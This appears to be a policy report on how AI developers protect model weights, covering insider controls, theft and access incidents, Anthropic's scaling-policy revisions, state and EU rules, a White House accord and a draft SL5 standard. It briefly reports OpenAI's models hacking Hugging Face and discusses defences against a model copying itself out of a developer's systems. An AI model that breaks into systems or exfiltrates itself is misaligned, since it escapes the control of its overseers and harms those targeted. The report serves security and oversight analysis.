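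Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It says it vets employees strictly and monitors for insider threats. It has set up a national security advisory council, whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. It warned investors in a filing that governments and competitors might put pressure on employees after they join, which a background check at hiring cannot detect.

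Meta's group developing its most advanced AI works in a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This is the clearest example of a rule that applies to senior people, whom organisations often exempt.

Restricted offices probably protect algorithmic insights more than weights. They keep employees on other teams from overhearing conversations or photographing whiteboards, but the weights are on servers, which an employee may be able to reach from a desk in any building they are allowed to enter. Restricted offices also don't prevent theft by the people who work in them, who have access to the most valuable information.

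Intelligence officers know how foreign governments recruit spies, but a developer that hires them still has to give them enough authority to act on what they find. The NSA had many such officers when Snowden copied its documents. Strict vetting is also hard to assess without details. For example, Anthropic's public statements do not show whether it rescreens people with access to weights every six months, as RAND expects at SL3.

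### Known thefts and break-ins

Incidents give some idea of where protections were missing. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key (a password that a program uses to reach a model). The key gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, which was not then on general release. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors did not reach any weights or customer data, according to ai.rud.is.

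The response was fast, but it came two weeks late. Fortunately, Anthropic could withdraw the key, but it could not have recalled the weights if they had leaked. The incident also shows that a company's insiders include many people who are not its employees.

Another mistake that came to light in April had lasted much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on conversations with outside contractors since May 2025. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. These filters do not protect weights, but the case shows how a company assessing itself could sincerely report that a control is in place when a forgotten exemption has switched it off for thousands of people.

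OpenAI has had at least two break-ins. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal discussion forum and stole details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the theft from *The New York Times* in July 2024. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). An intruder who breaks into one part of a company cannot necessarily copy its model weights. Still, Hacktron has far fewer resources than the crime syndicates that a developer at SL3 should be able to withstand.

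Other developers have exposed private models and data through simple mistakes. In 2025 an xAI employee published an API key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private models. A security company warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In January 2025, researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who meant to share some AI training data also exposed 38 terabytes of private files, including passwords and over 30,000 internal messages.

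Microsoft has also suffered two serious attacks by states. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A government review found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic system to replace them. Some months later, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor login, and went on to read the email of Microsoft's senior executives. Neither attack is known to have reached model weights, but both exploited neglected maintenance at a company with enormous resources and a large security business.

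In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted a copy online. Meta had chosen to give outsiders the file, so the leak is not good evidence about how it protects models it keeps to itself.

These cases are an incomplete sample. Developers may not notice a theft, and they may not announce one they do notice, as OpenAI's silence about the forum shows. A company with no known incidents may have good security, or it may have failed to detect or disclose an incident.

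### How the developers compare

The table adds what is known about Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek. A developer may have a protection that is marked "Unknown". "Reportedly" marks information from the press that the company has not published.

| Developer | Published controls | Insider measures | Outside verification | Known access incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten named controls on weights | Two-party approval, vetting, staff monitoring | General security certificates; disputed rating on RAND's scale | Contractors used an unreleased model, 2026 |
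| OpenAI | Approval by several people; restricted outgoing connections | Reportedly closed office areas, fingerprint checks and limits on who knows what | General security certificates; rating on RAND's scale | Forum theft, 2023; Hacktron break-in, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google-wide hardware keys and second-person review of code; controls specific to weights unknown | Reportedly stricter approval of research papers; otherwise unknown | Unknown for weights | Ding's theft of chip and software secrets, 2022–23 |
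| Meta | Unknown | Reportedly a closed building | Unknown | Llama leak, 2023 |
| Microsoft | Company-wide security programme; controls specific to weights unknown | Unknown | Government review of the 2023 email theft | Exposed AI research files, 2023; Chinese and Russian attacks, 2023–24 |
| xAI | Says it can stop a motivated thief without state backing; details unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Exposed key, 2025; alleged theft by an engineer, 2025 |
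| DeepSeek | Unknown | Reportedly kept some employees' passports | Unknown | Open database, 2025 |

Unlike most of the others, DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, so it has little reason to guard copies of those. It may still want to protect unreleased models and the methods behind them. *The Information* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was holding employees' passports, which would make it harder for rivals abroad to recruit them but would not stop someone in the office from copying a file.

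The table has too many gaps to be used for ranking the developers. Anthropic appears to have the most controls because it publishes the most about them, and its openness also adds to its list of incidents. A developer that had controls but published nothing about them would look the same in the table as one that had none.

### How good is the evidence?

Most of what is known comes from the companies or from people who spoke to journalists.

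| Type of evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Anthropic's ten controls; OpenAI's 2024 description of its systems | The company chooses what to disclose, and nobody outside has to check it |
| Leak to the press | OpenAI's office restrictions; Meta's closed building | The source may know only part of the company or want to influence opinion |
| Outside estimate | The ratings on RAND's scale | The assessors may not have seen the internal systems |
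| Audit | General security certificates; the government review of Microsoft | None of these examples tested whether an attacker could copy model weights |

Company statements are more believable when they are specific or embarrassing. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it claims to protect against, and that admission is more believable than a promise to take security seriously because it is both. Employees can also contradict a specific claim if it is false, and an auditor could test it.

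General security certificates are based on real audits, but they don't prove that a developer's model weights are secure. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme with SOC 2 and two international standards, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. The company decides which systems the audit covers, so a developer could pass while leaving its weights open to an attack outside the audit's scope.

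Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can request an outside review of the risk report but, as thezvi points out, had not done so for the August edition. A reviewer with access to the unredacted report and the systems could test the controls directly.

### Which protections have developers adopted?

Developers seem to have made the most progress on ordinary security practices. Anthropic and Google both use hardware login keys, and Anthropic also restricts which devices and programs its employees can use. But the exposed xAI key, the open DeepSeek database and Microsoft's old test account show that capable companies still leave gaps in these practices. All three involved something outside the main systems, where general security rules either did not apply or were not enforced.

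Anthropic and OpenAI use some of the controls that slow research. Both say they require approval for access to weights and restrict outgoing data, and OpenAI reportedly keeps some technology offline. This is more than one would expect from the history of PGP or the compliance budget, since these controls affect researchers every working day. Neither company has published enough to establish how many people the rules cover, how often it grants exemptions or how much delay it accepts. Rosen's advice to isolate systems and restrict employees' access suggests she considers the current controls too weak.

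There is little public evidence that AI developers have controls that take years to prepare. Former intelligence officers could help a developer build a vetting programme like the government's, but hiring them is only a first step. Meta's building keeps out other employees, which is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. A developer might reasonably keep a shielded facility or a purpose-built chip secret, so the lack of reports does not prove that nobody is working on one. But Anthropic says it cannot yet stop states that use novel attacks, which implies that any such work at Anthropic had not produced a finished defence by August 2026.

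## What happened to AI developers' written security commitments?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not protect them well enough. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026 and kept the old ones online, so anyone can compare what it promised with what it later did.

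### The original promise

Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of abilities with precautions. If a model reached the next level's abilities, Anthropic had to have that level's security in place or pause until it did.

ASL-3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to be able to steal such a model's weights, and states should be unable to without significant expense. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

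Many voluntary security rules carry no penalty, but failing to meet this one could hold up Anthropic's next model. The rule's weakness was that Anthropic wrote the standard, judged its own compliance, and could change the standard with its board's approval, whereas a bank cannot rewrite its examiners' rules.

Anthropic loosened two parts of its 2023 promise before any of its models triggered ASL-3. By March 2025, its ASL-3 standard excluded state programmes that targeted the company. That may be compatible with the 2023 wording, since a targeted operation is expensive, but Anthropic no longer promised to make theft costly for states. It also dropped its commitment to define each safety level before building models that reached the level below. When it released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, its security standard for ASL-4 was little more than a statement that it would protect model weights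 from states.

Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 were much more specific. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of controls, some already in place. Employees would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting approval. Researchers would have tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and the security team would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

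### The May 2025 change on insiders

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders its ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The table compares the earlier wording with the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the company would reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", from people with no access to systems that process weights |
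| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Anyone who has access to those systems or can request it, and anyone working for a state |

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company chose the higher standard as a precaution, according to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

Anthropic explained the change in terms of the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. One was that many amateurs might use a model to make weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get that help by jailbreaking the public version (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) than by using a stolen copy. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The other danger was from models that could automate research, which Anthropic thought came mainly from what those models might do inside the company.

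Critics replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who wanted weapons. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Criminal groups were still in scope, so the company had promised to stop a criminal from stealing a model through an employee's account, but not to stop the employee from doing the same. Hardware keys make accounts harder to take over, but they do not entirely separate the threat from criminals from the threat from employees.

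Critics suspected from the timing that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. If so, its policy required it to adopt temporary measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of comparable models. Changing a footnote was much easier. But the company may have had adequate temporary measures, and no public evidence settles the question.

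A later personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, lends the suspicion some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that some people thought ASL-3 meant that even technical employees with authorised access could not steal the weights, while others thought it meant something weaker. He considered the stronger goal unrealistic in the time available. The old footnote did not clearly require that goal, because "most insider risk" was vague, but the new footnote ruled it out.

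### Were cloud companies' staff insiders?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised that ASL-3 would protect model weights from corporate espionage teams. Copies of the weights ran in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own AI businesses. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights.

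He considered such a theft unlikely and did not think using these data centres was especially reckless. He complained that the company's actions did not match its written promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company ran its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He would not discuss particular partners. Karnofsky replied that Habryka's scenario had been out of scope since the May change, because people at a cloud company with authorised access counted as insiders. He cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider, which he thought supported this reading.

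Karnofsky then said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves. He did not know why the footnote refers instead to access to systems that process weights, which could cover many more people. Habryka answered that most data centre managers would not be authorised to access the weights. On Karnofsky's reading, they were therefore not sophisticated insiders, and the company did have to protect the weights from them.

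The two sides also disagreed about whether the theft was feasible. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon had designed its servers so that none of its staff could read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that physical access makes many attacks easier, and that Anthropic itself had recommended protections not yet standard in data centres.

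Habryka had the better argument about the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees". It listed corporate espionage teams separately, with no exception for its suppliers. Another clause required it to document how models in a partner's data centre would meet the standard. Security specialists commonly use "insider" as broadly as Karnofsky does, but an executive who orders the theft of another company's model is also clearly engaging in corporate espionage.

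That does not prove a breach. The standard was to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts, which does not require stopping every attempt, and outsiders did not know what protections the cloud companies had agreed to. The policy also let Anthropic's chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy decide what ambiguous wording meant, and the company would aim to clarify that wording in the next update. Anthropic dropped the list of attackers from the next version and now uses its risk reports to describe the attackers it plans for.

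### What the policy did inside the company

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's, so he had a reason to emphasise the old version's faults. But he also accepted responsibility for some of those faults, and parts of his account are awkward for the company.

According to Karnofsky, the policy prompted a concerted effort across Anthropic to reach ASL-3 security. Much of this work went into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, a control the October 2024 list had not mentioned. He thought the policy worked mainly because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal, so any team that obstructed it had to explain why. His clearest example was protection against jailbreaks, which needed help from many departments with other priorities.

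He thought the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable investment and was glad the company had expanded its security staff. But he worried that focusing on weights had drawn effort away from the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks. The access incidents at AI developers support his concern, since several began with a forgotten account or an exposed key.

Karnofsky also thought Anthropic probably met the weaker reading of ASL-3 even without limits on outgoing data. If he is right, those limits, the policy's best-known security achievement, went beyond what the final wording required. The staff who built them were working toward an ambitious goal that the company had not exactly defined.

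The policy had made work on ASL-3 urgent, but it did not do the same for ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach the abilities that would require ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from states by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the deadline came later.

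The threat of a pause also put pressure on the people assessing the models, because the company could suffer severe damage if they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. A severe penalty discourages honesty when the organisation that would suffer it also decides whether it applies. Karnofsky did not think the assessors had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track.

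### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separated what the company would do on its own from what the company thought the whole industry should do.

| | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing protection | ASL-3 security for models that need it | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Protection against states | Required once models passed certain thresholds | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, recommended for the whole industry |
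| If security falls short | Pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Future improvements | Broad standards for higher levels | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on each model's abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go well beyond its own plans. It recommends that developers of models that could greatly speed up AI research be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such models includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff. It also promised research projects on unusually strong security.

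Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument about the harm of delay, but a weaker one about the benefit of security, because security measures make a developer's own weights safer whatever its rivals do.

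### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's commitments took rivals' behaviour into account from the beginning and gave it more weight over time. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable to release its own. Williams and Freund found only a narrow exception in that version, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

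Version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case, it will wait until it matches them. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any rival's better protection that costs no more, though this may not involve a delay.

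The second situation may never arise, no matter how good rivals' security becomes, because one secretive competitor could leave Anthropic without the strong evidence it needs.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also made their promises conditional in the early 2025 versions of their frameworks. Google DeepMind matched dangerous abilities to security levels based on RAND's, but presented these levels as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI made firmer commitments, requiring stronger security for models with "High" capability and saying it would halt development of "Critical" ones until it had specified adequate protections. But it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change and stayed more protective than that developer.

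| Developer and date | How rivals' conduct affects the promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Rivals' models are no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It may lower its requirements if a rival lacks equivalent protections |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It will delay only if it has a clear lead, or to match competitors that all have strong protections |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption may depend on similar adoption by others |
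| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements after a rival's less protected release |

Under terms like these, one careless developer can give all the others a reason to do less about security. Competition already encourages developers to delay controls that slow research, and these clauses let them do so without breaking a promise.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics say the revisions tend to come just before a requirement would take effect. Anthropic narrowed its commitment to protect against insiders just before its first ASL-3 model, and dropped the requirement to protect model weights from states when its leaders thought they might soon need to meet it. The Pentagon similarly suspended outside assessments of its contractors four months before they were due to begin. Both organisations had reasons besides convenience, but a requirement provides no protection if it is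 withdrawn before it takes effect.

Karnofsky answered that he had always expected to revise the policy, and that an openly explained change was better than abandoning the policy at the last moment. He did not believe any leading developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. He admitted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had committed to such a pause.

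Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections. But they worried that other developers would weaken their promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

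They suggested that the company could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. Anthropic came close in its 2025 policy, which said it expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. Version 3.0 contains no such figure, although outsiders could have checked a staffing number more easily than most security claims.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it announced that it had launched the promised security research projects, only about five weeks after publishing the goal, though starting a project is much easier than producing a working defence. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

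The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, strengthened one transparency rule and weakened another. Anthropic now has to show where it has removed material from a public risk report, so readers can tell where it is incomplete. But it no longer has to share the full report with all employees who have ordinary clearance, only with at least 200 people, so fewer employees can notice if the public version is misleading. Security at about SL4 is still only a recommendation for the industry.

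### What the commitment changed

The best evidence that Anthropic's policy improved security comes from ASL-3. That goal was close, partly under the company's control, and covered protections that staff knew how to build. Anthropic hired more security staff and limited outgoing data. It had planned two-party approval in October 2024 and included it in its list of controls by February 2026. Some of this would probably have happened without the policy, since OpenAI, which wasn't subject to it, had described similar controls in June 2024.

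No comparable evidence exists for the more distant promises. Anthropic has never announced that it paused training because of inadequate security, and its August 2026 risk report kept the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and states. The policy did not lead the company to build protections against these attackers early.

Anthropic's largest known shift of staff to security work came in April 2026, after it had dropped its general promise to pause. The new roadmap may have helped prompt this shift, but so may the arrival of Mythos.

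## What now pushes AI developers to secure their models?

Anthropic could revise its security policy whenever its board agreed. A developer cannot change a law, a contract or an insurance policy on its own, so these should be harder to escape. How much they help depends on whether they require a specific level of protection against thieves and insiders, who checks, what a developer loses if it fails, and when the requirement takes effect. As of December 2026, no outside body both requires American developers to reach a specific security level for their model weights and tests whether they have.

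### State laws that enforce the developer's own plan

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying by insiders or outsiders, but the developer decides how strong that protection is. A company could therefore comply by publishing a plan to reach RAND's SL2 and then reaching it.

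The law adds penalties that voluntary policies lacked. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about following the framework. However, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and it may redact passages to protect its security or trade secrets. Anthropic could probably have narrowed its promise about insiders just as easily under this law as it did in 2025.

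SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. It protects some employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the people most likely to reveal that a published control doesn't work. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, but unauthorised copying of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model and used it quietly for research, the developer might not have to report the theft to the state.

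New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state law. If auditors only compare a developer with its own framework, a weak framework will pass. They could still find controls that are documented but not implemented, as inspectors did at the NSA.

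Federal politicians may still override these laws. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has already tried to do so. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can show that they comply. A March 2025 draft would have committed signatories to RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version, published that July, sets no minimum RAND level. Each signatory instead writes its own "Security Goal", naming the attackers it means to stop.

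The goal a signatory chooses must cover both insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, vetting people who could access them and regularly reviewing who has access. A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

Anthropic signed the Code, but its standard does not cover threats from employees who work with systems that process weights. It could argue that covering the rest of its staff satisfies the Code's rule on insider threats. That would be a weak interpretation, since the excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal a model. The European Commission would have to decide whether to accept it.

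OpenAI and Google signed too. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the relevant one here. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories also agree to report serious security breaches involving a model, including theft of its weights, generally within five days. Unlike California's rule, this requirement applies even if no one is hurt.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

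In the Gordon–Loeb example, a developer that would lose $1 billion from a theft did best by spending about $45 million on extra security. A $1 million fine for every theft would raise that amount by only about $27,000. A $600 million fine would raise it to $59 million and reduce the remaining risk from 5.5 to 4.3 percent, assuming that the Commission learns of every theft and always imposes the maximum.

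### A White House accord about how models behave

The US federal government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies should have under the accord: controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings.

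The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to have met. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

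These deadlines are short, but they address a different problem from weight theft. The first layer covers risks such as models helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and models breaking into systems themselves. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* likewise describes controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Neither description includes stopping a person from stealing the weights.

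Recent events probably explain this emphasis. Duball attributes the latest push for safety to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents. No publicly known theft of a leading developer's most advanced weights has caused similar alarm.

An auditor could still look at weight security if a developer asked. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who can do them. The gap is still real, and experience in the payment card industry shows that a scanner paid by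 a shop can easily pass an insecure website.

The accord sets no formal penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Publicity may have some effect. All six companies have the same deadlines, so it would be embarrassing to be the only one without an auditor in January, though hiring one with a narrow brief would be much less embarrassing.

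Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, although their data centres run Anthropic's models. Its wording allows the measures to become law later, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### What the Pentagon can demand as a customer

The US government has more power over companies that want to sell to it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and defines that AI to include model weights. The framework has to address insider threats, tampering and theft. The Pentagon is then supposed to put the requirements into its contracts.

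This comes closer than the accord to the protections RAND recommends. But the act specifies no RAND level, and it set a June 2026 date for a progress report to Congress but none for contractors to comply. It also directs the Pentagon to build on existing programmes such as CMMC, whose outside assessments have been suspended since July. An AI framework built on CMMC could therefore begin with self-attestation.

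The requirements would also cover only the AI that the Pentagon acquires. A developer's most valuable model may be one that it uses only internally, as Anthropic did with Model 2. A developer could secure a separate copy for military customers in a government-approved data centre while leaving its research systems unchanged. If the Pentagon wants the whole company to be secure, it will have to require that in the contract.

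### Insurers and shareholders

Cyber insurers pay when a customer suffers a breach, so many now ask whether an applicant uses multi-factor login before selling a policy. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor login much more widely than it did. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

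That is a serious consequence, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack. Until then it had relied on the customer's own statement. An insurer could inspect a large AI developer more carefully, since a single policy might justify the cost of a visit.

The larger difficulty is that cyber policies commonly exclude the value of a company's own stolen trade secrets. They pay for costs such as investigating a breach, restoring systems and notifying customers. If an insurer will not pay for stolen weights, it has little reason to insist on two-party approval for copying them. The available cover is also small compared with the possible loss. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is 3 percent of a $10 billion loss.

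Shareholders have more at stake, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Constantin quotes the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator: "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by applicants using false identities. Under American law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the filing contained a material false statement or a misleading omission, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

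The words "We have been" matter because a company can get into legal trouble for presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had concealed a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. An appeals court had allowed their case to continue partly because Alphabet's filings treated such problems as hypothetical.

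So a listed developer has good reason to be honest about its security, but it can be honest without being secure. Warning that spies may steal its models protects the company from lawsuits but doesn't make the models harder to steal. Lawyers may also advise against publishing the specific claims that outsiders would learn most from, such as the number of people who can copy the weights, because specific claims are easier to prove false.

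The case against SolarWinds shows how difficult it can be to punish a company for overstating its security. Russian hackers had put malicious code into its software, and in 2023 the SEC accused the company of misleading investors about its defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025. SolarWinds had separately agreed to pay shareholders $26 million.

SEC rules adopted in 2023 also require listed companies to disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). The government can allow a delay for national security. OpenAI could keep the theft from its internal forum quiet in 2023 partly because it had no such duty. Anthropic would find it hard to call a known theft of its best model's weights immaterial. But the deadline starts only once the company has noticed the incident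 and judged it material.

### A draft standard for the hardest attackers

Laws that let developers choose their own security level would be more useful if there were a detailed public standard to adopt. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of one in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest of RAND's security levels into instructions engineers can follow. It uses ten families of controls from a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already know, and states what needs to be stricter for AI.

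The draft starts with measures that take years to prepare, because a developer that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to begin them now. It leaves many ordinary controls to later versions, so a developer that did everything in the first draft would still not reach SL5.

Its main idea is a small, isolated area called a weight enclave, inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and digitally signed software can run in the enclave, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. They can do faster, less restricted experiments elsewhere in the larger network. Many researchers would therefore avoid the strictest rules, but those who need direct access to the weights, for example to study a model's inner workings, would not.

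Physical limits restrict how much data can leave an enclave. People have to carry anything larger on encrypted storage devices. Each enclave must be in one building, so a developer that trains a model across several data centres might have to change its methods completely or stop training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

The draft sorts staff into five levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at the higher ones. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. One of them must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state, and think it may need government help.

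Chip makers would have to help as well. The draft gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely partly on a separate processor in the host computer to protect data in memory. Commercial suppliers also generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, which supports Habryka's worry about people with access to the machines in a cloud company's data centre. A developer cannot add these protections itself, so it has to persuade suppliers to include them years before the chips go on sale.

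In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's Jason Clinton, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others. They state that this does not imply endorsement, and the draft names no developer that has committed to meeting the standard. Building an enclave could require a data centre, a much larger commitment than the staff time needed to help write a standard.

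The SL5 Task Force has tried to make the decision easier by splitting it in two. A developer would prepare the buildings, hardware and staff in advance, and could then switch to SL5 within about six months. This postpones most of the disruption to research but not the heavy spending, which a developer counting only its own losses is least likely to do early. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a change of course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

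Concern about models' behaviour may also help the draft. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against a model trying to copy itself out of a developer's systems overlap substantially with defences against states. A company that limits outgoing data to satisfy an auditor under the White House accord would also make it harder for people to steal its models.

### RAND's four options

Someone still has to decide whether developers must meet a standard. Mitch and colleagues set out four possible approaches, and the table gives their rating of each.

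| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security compulsory for high-risk developers; inspectors visit and test defences | High | High | High |
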